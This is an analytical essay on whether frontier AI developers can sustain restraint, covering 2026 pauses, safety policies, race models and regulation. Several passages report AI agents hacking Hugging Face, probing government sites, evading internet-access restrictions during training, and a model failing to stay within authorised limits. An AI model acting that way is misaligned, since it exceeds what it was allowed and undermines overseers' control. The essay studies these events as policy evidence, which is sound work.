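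The next safeguards also looked impractical. Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed theft in time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Under the old policy, finding that a model was dangerous would have triggered such a pause or a similar measure, which gave the company a reason not to make the finding.

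Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Some say employees had assured them for years that the policy was binding, and that people chose jobs partly because of it. They also argue that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he admits it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund also think Anthropic didn't correct this impression.

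They were less troubled by the loss of the commitment, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They would rather it admitted this than kept the promise on paper and backed out later. Even so, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have caused a scandal, while publishing a report that admits to high risk probably won't.

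The two sides disagree about Anthropic's honesty, but both accounts are evidence that unconditional caution is unstable. If the critics are right, Anthropic made a real promise and dropped it when it saw what it would have to give up to keep it. If Karnofsky is right, the company never made an unconditional promise, and he thinks making one would have been unwise.

Later revisions restored a little of the old language. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it, and by July it said it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Any company is already free to pause, so the new wording signals an intention but does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

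### When safeguards depend on rivals

All three leading developers have published rules that let their caution depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the reduction publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind set fewer conditions, writing in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

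Anthropic's version 3.0 does the opposite, starting with weaker safeguards and strengthening them if certain conditions hold. Its strictest promises cover "highly capable" models, which it defined at the time as those able to produce, in one year, two years' worth of AI progress at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until its lead is no longer significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, but it cannot yet make a comparable one.

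The change of starting point matters because developers know little about one another. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. When it was unsure under the old policy, the strict rule applied, but now the lenient one does. Suppose that five competitors have highly capable models, that all five are careful, and that Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. It would have evidence about all five only 33% of the time, so about two-thirds of the time it would not have to match them. Karnofsky describes these promises as a signal of intentions, not a robust solution to the coordination problem.

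OpenAI's clause has a different weakness, which is that the least careful developer could largely determine how careful OpenAI has to be. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI's score 8, and a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards that score 3. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above 3.

Still, conditional caution can be more stable than an unconditional promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing holds because each company knows that if it speeds up, its rival will notice and speed up too. Similarly, a developer gains less by cutting its safeguards if it expects others to cut theirs in response. But these clauses are a weak form of that threat, since they allow a company to respond without committing it to do so.

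### What developers held back in 2026

In the year's first act of restraint, Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for four months, which by Amodei's estimate used up much of the company's lead. Despite the hold, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day the company announced it, according to Tech Trenches, a blog whose author is highly critical of Anthropic.

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an alarming example that every developer could see. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that it then paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks in August. It also postponed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Six days after that run began, OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

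*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the largest developers endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. Agreeing required no sacrifice, but Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private.

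A larger pause followed when OpenAI stopped training its latest models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), linked the pause to incidents during the summer and reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) instead attributes the pause to an event on 20 September, when an agent in training evaded restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably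 stay within its authorised limits.

Employees also pressed for a way to slow down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The signatories noted that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. As the title indicates, they wanted developers to be able to slow down. This is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown, and a company can endorse it without delaying anything. But developers compete hard for these employees, so their letter may influence a company more than the same letter from outsiders would.

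On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model. The start would move from November to January, or later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

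Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

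IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic continued smaller research projects but also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use of one. Products already on sale were unaffected, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

Anthropic also began experimenting with a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers will not use the model to make future models more capable, but they may use it for safety, alignment and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use.

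| When (2026) | What the developer did | What it gave up | Reason it gave | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic withheld Mythos-class models from general release | "A significant chunk" of a lead of several months | Risk of cyberattacks | Amodei, quoted by Tech Trenches |
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning and postponed its largest run | Two weeks of training; the large run waited until 28 August | Stronger controls after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
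| By 25 September | OpenAI paused training and other work on its most capable models | Progress on those models, for no fixed period | Agents that evaded restrictions | Associated Press; Press Trust of India |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Poor results in internal safety tests | Reuters |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety and security | ABC News |
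| Announced 30 November | Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models | Sales of those models, for no fixed period | Models below the required standard | IANS |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic began waiting before it uses a new model to build the next | 14 days for each such model | Time to examine the model | Mathur, IANS |

### What rivals did meanwhile

Google did not wait for Anthropic before releasing new models, although Hassabis supported slower development in general and had endorsed Amodei's essay in September. That same month, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The last of Google's four autumn releases, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, and Google says it ranks first on an independent index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker.

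Karnofsky had expected something like this in February, when he wrote that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity. For that reason, he denied that the situation was a prisoner's dilemma. Both players in that dilemma prefer mutual caution to a race, but a company that hopes to overtake a waiting leader may not.

However, the Gemini releases don't prove that Google was exploiting Anthropic's delay. A model released in October reflects training decisions made months earlier, when Google could not have known about the delay. The cautious companies also kept competing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, as Tech Trenches points out, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. A better measure of the delay's effect will be the gap between the companies' models in 2027, when the delayed model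 would have reached customers.

### Was caution affordable?

The most hopeful explanation is that the developers learned they could be careful without ruining their businesses. Anthropic withheld its best models for four months and still completed the largest initial public offering on record in November, raising $81 billion. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News. Amodei has also claimed that Anthropic gave up revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points", and the company has survived.

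But the share price is very weak evidence of what the delay cost, because investors already knew about it. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, listed the delay among the risks of buying the shares. The company wrote that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Funds that copy a major share index also had to buy the stock on 30 November, which would have raised the price whatever Amodei wrote.

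The delay also won't lose Anthropic any sales until the date the model would otherwise have gone on sale. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers. If developers can afford caution, we should expect Anthropic to be willing in 2027 to extend the delay if its safety work is unfinished, and to lengthen the 14-day wait. We should also expect rivals to begin accepting delays of their own. This explanation will look much weaker if customers leave while the new model is late and Anthropic then hurries the next one.

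### Will it outlast the shock?

Most of the restraint came after July. OpenAI's August and September pauses followed incidents involving its own agents, and the statements of 12 September came about two months after the Hugging Face attack. This timing fits the models in which an accident raises a developer's estimate of the danger and makes pacing worthwhile. It also suggests that developers may become less cautious as they forget the incidents.

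Two cases fit this explanation less well. Anthropic withheld Mythos months before the attack because of what the model could do, rather than anything it had done. Amodei also denies that any incident prompted the November delay, although fear after a recent shock may be part of why a company sets itself a higher standard. Under this explanation, delays would become shorter and rarer if 2027 passed without a serious incident, and another serious incident would bring a new round of pauses within weeks. The American nuclear industry set up INPO nine months after Three Mile Island, while people were still alarmed, and INPO kept operating after the alarm faded. AI developers will reach the same point after the Hugging Face attack in April 2027.

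### Who decides when a pause ends?

Sceptics think the pauses were too short and too private to prove much. Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory progress and whether a use of a new model is safety work, which the 14-day rule allows, or capability work, which it forbids. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone who checks the 14 days or publishes a record of them, but still believes that Anthropic did change something, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences.

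A single six-week delay slows a rapidly accelerating company only slightly. ABC News reports that METR, after a review inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic kept up this doubled speed for a year but lost six of the 52 weeks completely, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in a year at the earlier speed.

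The 14-day wait is also short, but its effect would grow if development sped up. With a new frontier model every four months, researchers would be without the newest model's help about 11% of the time, though they could use the previous one meanwhile. With a new model every month, that share would rise to nearly half. This is why Amodei compares such a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

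If the sceptics are right, Anthropic will announce in January that it is satisfied and start training on the new schedule, and OpenAI will lift its own pause in much the same way. But the same would happen if the safety work had succeeded. Outsiders could tell the difference only if the companies had published in advance what they needed to achieve, and later published evidence that they had achieved it.

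### Did it serve other ends?

The most cynical explanation is that the restraint was good for business or politics. Tech Trenches lists Anthropic's warnings about AI in 2026 and finds that each was issued close to a product launch or financing event. The November essay appeared eleven days after the company's shares began trading. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, wrote in September that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, their appeals would prove to be either a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to their own advantage, or "an election-season psyop". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a small AI company, argues that strict rules for frontier developers would let the established ones write those rules and keep newcomers out.

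Timing is weak evidence when a company has so many launches and share sales. If Anthropic had ten such events spread evenly over a year, an announcement on a random day would have a 58% chance of falling within ten days of one. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't prove anyone chose the dates. Both companies also met at least part of Sacks's challenge. OpenAI paused training within two weeks, and Anthropic's delay continued after the November elections, when an election-season stunt would have lost its purpose.

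Political self-interest probably played some part. Berkowitz observed in September, when members of Congress were demanding action, that public restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. But a selfish motive does not make caution less stable, because a company will maintain caution that attracts investors or keeps regulators friendly for as long as the reward lasts. Self-interest would be a poor guide to safety, though, because the company would choose measures that look good over those that work, and would stop when nobody was watching.

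If this explanation is right, developers in 2027 will announce restraint mainly around share sales and debates over new laws, and will rarely make sacrifices they don't publicise. Anthropic's October disclosure is weak evidence against the explanation, because the company told investors that the delay was a risk a month before Amodei presented it to the public as an example.

The four explanations can all be partly true, and 2026 offered few chances to tell them apart. OpenAI's pauses came soon after incidents, and Anthropic withheld Mythos while it had a lead. A much harder test would be whether a developer holds back a finished model that fails its safety tests when a rival is already selling a better one and there has been no serious incident for a year.

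## Whether restraint needs a rule that binds every developer

Each delay in 2026 was one company's decision, and its rivals were free to continue. A common rule, a limit that binds every competitor by law or enforceable agreement, would remove that freedom. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to calculate how much difference such a rule would make.

Gan's model follows three developers from the point where AI can automate software engineering to the point where it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between serving customers and research that makes its models more capable. More capability research gets a developer through the dangerous period sooner. If any of the three causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything.

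In Gan's main case, a company that gets through safely keeps a value of 1, and one of the three competing companies also wins a commercial prize worth 3. If the companies are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize and an expected payoff of 2. A month's head start raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to about 35%, which adds 2.5% to its expected payoff. Being paid a month earlier adds another 0.25%, so hurrying by a month raises the expected payoff by 2.75% in total.

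Hurrying also adds danger. Let V be the amount by which the total hazard, summed over all months, would fall if all three companies delayed by a month. Each company produces a third of the hazard, so one that hurries alone adds V/3 to the hazard everyone faces. It considers its own possible loss but not its rivals', so it will slow down only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which requires V to be at least 8.25%.

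If all three companies have to slow down equally, nobody's chance of winning changes. A month's delay then costs them only the 0.25% for being paid later, and it removes the whole of V. They would all be better off with the delay whenever V is above 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower.

Faster research makes V larger. Racing companies speed up until V reaches 8.25%. At that point they put half their computing power into research, cross the dangerous period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits them best, they put 0.06% into research, take 69 months and run a 5.8% risk. If the rule also requires them to put 25% of their computing power into safety, the risk falls to 4.1%.

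A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt. The companies still finish within six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months they would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, and 0.06% of that is over three times what the racing companies initially devote to research. If computing power grew more slowly, they would take longer to finish.

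A shorter delay would still help. If the rule can delay the companies by at most 12 months, the lowest achievable risk is 47%. The first year of delay removes 28 percentage points of risk, and the next 39 months remove another 41.

### When only one developer slows down

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three companies slows down and the other two respond as suits them.

| Research share of the careful company | Research share of each rival | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three had the careful company's share |
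|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 5.8% |

A company that almost stops its research achieves about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. Its rivals slow down a little instead of taking advantage, because each now has almost an even chance of the prize. They therefore have more to lose in a catastrophe, and each gains slightly less from another month's head start, about 2.25% instead of 2.5%.

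How rivals respond when one company slows down depends on the size of the prize. If one of three companies slows down slightly, the others also slow down when the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up when it is worth less. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so a slight slowdown by one company would not change its rivals' speed.

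Each company in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch and respond to each other, which is how they sustain pacing without a regulator. One developer's restraint could therefore achieve more than Gan's table suggests if its rivals could see it and expected to lose by ignoring it. But if all three companies only promised to keep to 0.06%, the promise would not last in Gan's model, because each would gain by speeding up again.

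### How far to trust the figures

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into research, then adjusted how strongly the contest rewards a head start until this was the companies' best choice. The model therefore shows what a common rule would change if developers raced this fast, but not that they will.

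The common rule still helps a great deal if the danger is smaller. When Gan starts from a 25% risk for racing companies, the rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest for the prize causes most of the racing at the 75% starting point, but at 25% the hazard externality accounts for slightly more of the extra risk than the contest does, averaging over the order in which the two are removed.

The calculation fails if the dangerous period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because no strength of contest then makes a 50% research share the companies' best choice. The same danger is concentrated in fewer months, so hurrying through them avoids more exposure. The calculation also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because companies would then put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5%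 to 10%, though the researchers were not asked to assume such a fast period of development. If safety researchers learned nothing as time passed, even a common rule would not slow development.

Gan's common rule is also only the one the companies would choose to maximise their joint profit. It leaves out everyone else's losses in a catastrophe, which would favour more caution, and the benefits people would get from having advanced AI sooner, which would favour less.

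### Limits on speed and their alternatives

A government could limit speed directly, or it could require more safety, make companies pay for harm, or subsidise careful work. Gan's model can be used to compare several of these. (The 16 and 37 months below follow from Gan's formula for the length of the period.)

| Change | Research share | Dangerous period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
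| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% of computing power must go to safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Each company counts its rivals' losses from the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving first no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common limit on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A safety standard that doesn't limit speed loses some of its effect because the companies respond by racing harder. Gan's formulas imply that the extra safety work would have cut the risk to about 46% if the companies had kept their research share at 50%. But safer development makes haste less dangerous, so they put all their remaining computing power into research, which cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. The same thing happens if safety research becomes more productive.

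Gan's model probably exaggerates the response because it leaves out companies' income from customers. A company in the model can spend 25% of its computing power on safety and 75% on research, leaving none for its customers, with no loss of income. Real developers need income from customers to pay for chips.

Liability would make companies count harm they now ignore. Gan does not model a liability law, but a perfect one would cut the risk at least as much as counting rivals' losses does in the table, from 75% to 33% without any speed limit. A real court could not do this, because a company worth $1 trillion that causes $50 trillion of damage can lose only $1 trillion, so it has reason to consider just 2% of the harm. If the catastrophe would destroy the company anyway, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful. Liability works better against smaller accidents, or if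 companies have to buy insurance in advance and the insurer charges careless ones more.

Amodei wants to keep existing liability law, under which companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and add regulation to it. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough by itself.

Subsidies meant to make AI safer can have the opposite effect. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager model developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, making computing power more expensive improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. If safety grows faster, making computing power cheaper is the better policy. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because a company far ahead of its rivals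 has little reason to neglect safety. Subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals also usually helps, but if it takes safety only somewhat more seriously, the subsidy often makes disaster more likely. A government would therefore have to judge which company is the most careful, by how much, and whether it is careful enough to deserve a large lead.

### If everyone published everything

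Gan's most surprising result is that completely open research would slow the companies to the same pace as the common rule. If every company published its findings about capability immediately, none could get ahead, so hurrying would not help any of them win the prize. Each company's research would also advance all three.

If one of three companies did enough extra research to bring everyone forward by a third of a month, it would gain a third of 0.25% from being paid sooner and add V/3 to the danger it faced. The gain and the added danger are both divided by three, so the company would want to slow down whenever V was above 0.25%, just as under the common rule. The usual argument for patents is that companies invest less in inventions their competitors can copy at once, but here less investment is safer.

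Gan describes three ways that real openness falls short of this. Companies publish late, and by Gan's figures a three-month lag would still improve the publisher's odds against a rival by about 25%. They also keep some research private, which gives them something to race for. Foreign developers, which the model leaves out, can read whatever American companies publish.

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, not its misuse by people. Open capability research might slow the leading companies, but it could enable more people to cause a disaster, as publishing a model's weights could.

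Publishing safety research has less of this drawback, but it does not stop the race, because each company keeps its lead and has the same reward for extending it.

### What the rules required by December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

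The text, much of which appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models during training and use, including for any tendency to hack other systems. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor must check that this monitoring works, and a committee of independent board members must oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

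The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord specifies neither an auditor nor a testing method, so each company can choose its own. Companies do not have to publish what the auditors find.

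Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much from hurrying as before. Its audits could lower the risk by improving safety work, but only within the limits of a safety standard. The signatories said it might one day make sense to turn the four layers into law, which would make them compulsory but change none of this.

State laws are binding but require less. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither state limits how fast a company may develop AI.

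Published frameworks may also reveal less than they seem to. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the California law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to. He doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling developer to game.

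The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. This gives the Commission some power to delay a release in Europe, but the Act sets no general limit on the pace of research.

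These penalties look small compared with the value of a lead. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would normally be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million for each violation. If a month's head start were worth 2.5% of a developer's value, as in Gan's main case, it would be worth $25 billion to a company valued at $1 trillion. Fines of this size may be enough to make companies file reports, but they would not make them give up a lead.

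### Amodei's five principles

Amodei used to support transparency laws because he thought it was too early for anything stricter. Earlier in 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which qualified outsiders test frontier models and the government can block unsafe releases. His November essay goes further and covers the speed of development as well. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

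- Developers must assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and must report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- Every frontier developer must admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer must wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
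- Regulators can stop developers from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability until safety has improved to match.

The first three are safety standards that would also let regulators stop the work. The last two limit speed. The fifth comes close to writing the safe path into law, but Amodei gives no values for the capability levels and leaves an agency to set them.

The waiting period is easier to apply and matters most if AI begins to build its own successors. If each model helped build the next, a 60-day wait would limit developers to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four, however fast the systems worked. The wait would do less to slow research by people or older models, which could continue during it. Developers could also divide one large improvement into several small ones so that no single model triggered the wait. To prevent this, an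 agency would need to measure progress since the last wait rather than since the last model.

The wait would apply to every American frontier developer, so it would mostly preserve their relative positions, as Gan's common rule does. It would not bind foreign developers. Amodei wants to combine the domestic rules with controls on chip exports to China and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres.

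### Protecting the incumbents

David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" has some merit, because fixed compliance costs favour large companies. If complying with the law costs $50 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $50 billion.

Anthropic's proposed framework, published with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is meant to avoid this by exempting smaller companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules wouldn't apply to an ordinary start-up, but the objection is stronger for a company trying to reach the frontier, because they would start to apply just as it became a serious competitor.

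The effect of a speed limit on competition also depends on its form. Requiring every company to slow its research by the same proportion would keep the leader in front, while barring everyone from passing a certain level of capability until safety catches up would make the leader wait as the others draw level. The fifth principle would therefore restrict Anthropic more than its rivals whenever Anthropic was ahead, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep newcomers out.

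In Gan's results, the risk is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. A rule that kept newcomers out could therefore make the race safer while enriching the established companies and leaving customers with less choice.

Brivael Le Pogam worries mainly about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei spends pages on how to make AI behave as people intend, but none on how to make the officials who could shut it down do so. This is a fair criticism of the November plan, although the earlier essay did ask for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That essay also proposed limiting the power to block models to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three.

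### When regulators are wrong

Regulators may also fail even when they act in good faith, and Amodei mentions two old reasons why. Officials often lack the information to make difficult economic trade-offs, a point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. People also usually can't foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to control, which is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

Karnofsky (2024) wrote in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that rules written too early may be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that waiting for a mature understanding of the risks could take decades. He suggested starting with rough voluntary practices and revising them often, as software companies do with their products. Frequent revision is easier for a company than for a legislature. Anthropic's framework would have the government review at least once a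 year which developers the law covers. This would help if the agency had the staff and authority to do it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They argue that if this is right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society better able to withstand harm.

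The harm from such a mistake depends on the length of the delay. Gan's common rule takes 51 months longer than the race. By the earlier estimate, which counted only the lives of people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 to 0.75 percentage points. A 51-month delay would therefore have to lower it by more than about 0.3 to 3.2 points. If the risk is close to Gan's figures and a catastrophe would mean extinction, the delay is easily worthwhile. If the total risk is 1%, the delay may not be worthwhile even if it eliminated that risk. A 90-day wait that an agency can extend risks much less and is easier to reverse.

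### A limit agreed by the developers

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. It proposes that frontier developers agree on a limit to how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

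They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also admit that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

They suggest measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, while a better model that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5. Perplexity is simple and continuous, so it could show that a model was approaching a limit before it reached it.

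But a developer can improve a model's abilities without improving its perplexity. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because the scores come from its internal code. If a law or agreement set a limit based on perplexity, developers would have a strong reason to focus on methods whose gains it doesn't measure.

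Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. Without those details, it is a promise to limit speed, the kind that the companies Gan describes would break. Amodei answers the last two questions by giving the decisions to public agencies with the power to stop the work, but he also does not say where the limits should be.

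### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

An agreement between developers could also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. Three companies that agreed to delay their next models would be limiting what their customers could buy.

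Good intentions are not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

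There is good reason to be suspicious when competitors cooperate on safety. In 1969 the American government accused the major carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced pollution, and they settled by agreeing not to conspire in this way. Developers could likewise use safety meetings to postpone expensive safeguards or share pricing plans.

Some agreements are riskier than others. Gan points to a law on joint research and standards, under which courts weigh the benefits of qualifying projects against the harm to competition. An agreement about how to test models would fit this law more easily than one about when to release them. Gan also cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which warned that even the regular meetings planned under the White House Accord might raise concerns. Slowing research would free computing power for customers in Gan's model, but it would also delay better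 products, so it is not clear that customers would gain.

Each developer can still lawfully slow down alone. Congress could exempt a narrow safety agreement from competition law, or it could require the delay, which would make an agreement unnecessary. OpenAI's plan relies on agreement between companies, but it still needs help from the law, because the agreement might be illegal without an exemption and each company would gain by breaking it if there were no penalties.

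## Whether rivals can see that caution is being kept

Fines and retaliation by rivals don't deter a developer that can speed up unnoticed, which is one reason for competitors to know more about one another. Two of the earlier models give conflicting results on whether knowing more about capabilities makes competitors more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, teams usually take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms find it harder to stay careful when they can hide theirs.

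### Knowing who is ahead

The earlier figures from Armstrong and colleagues' model are for the case where no team knows any team's capability, even its own. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster was 50%. It rises to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. Each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger team still wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3, which gives the 67% risk.

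If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. The second team values winning this way at about s − Δ and losing at s(1 − e), so it has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that is ahead by more than e can take full precautions.

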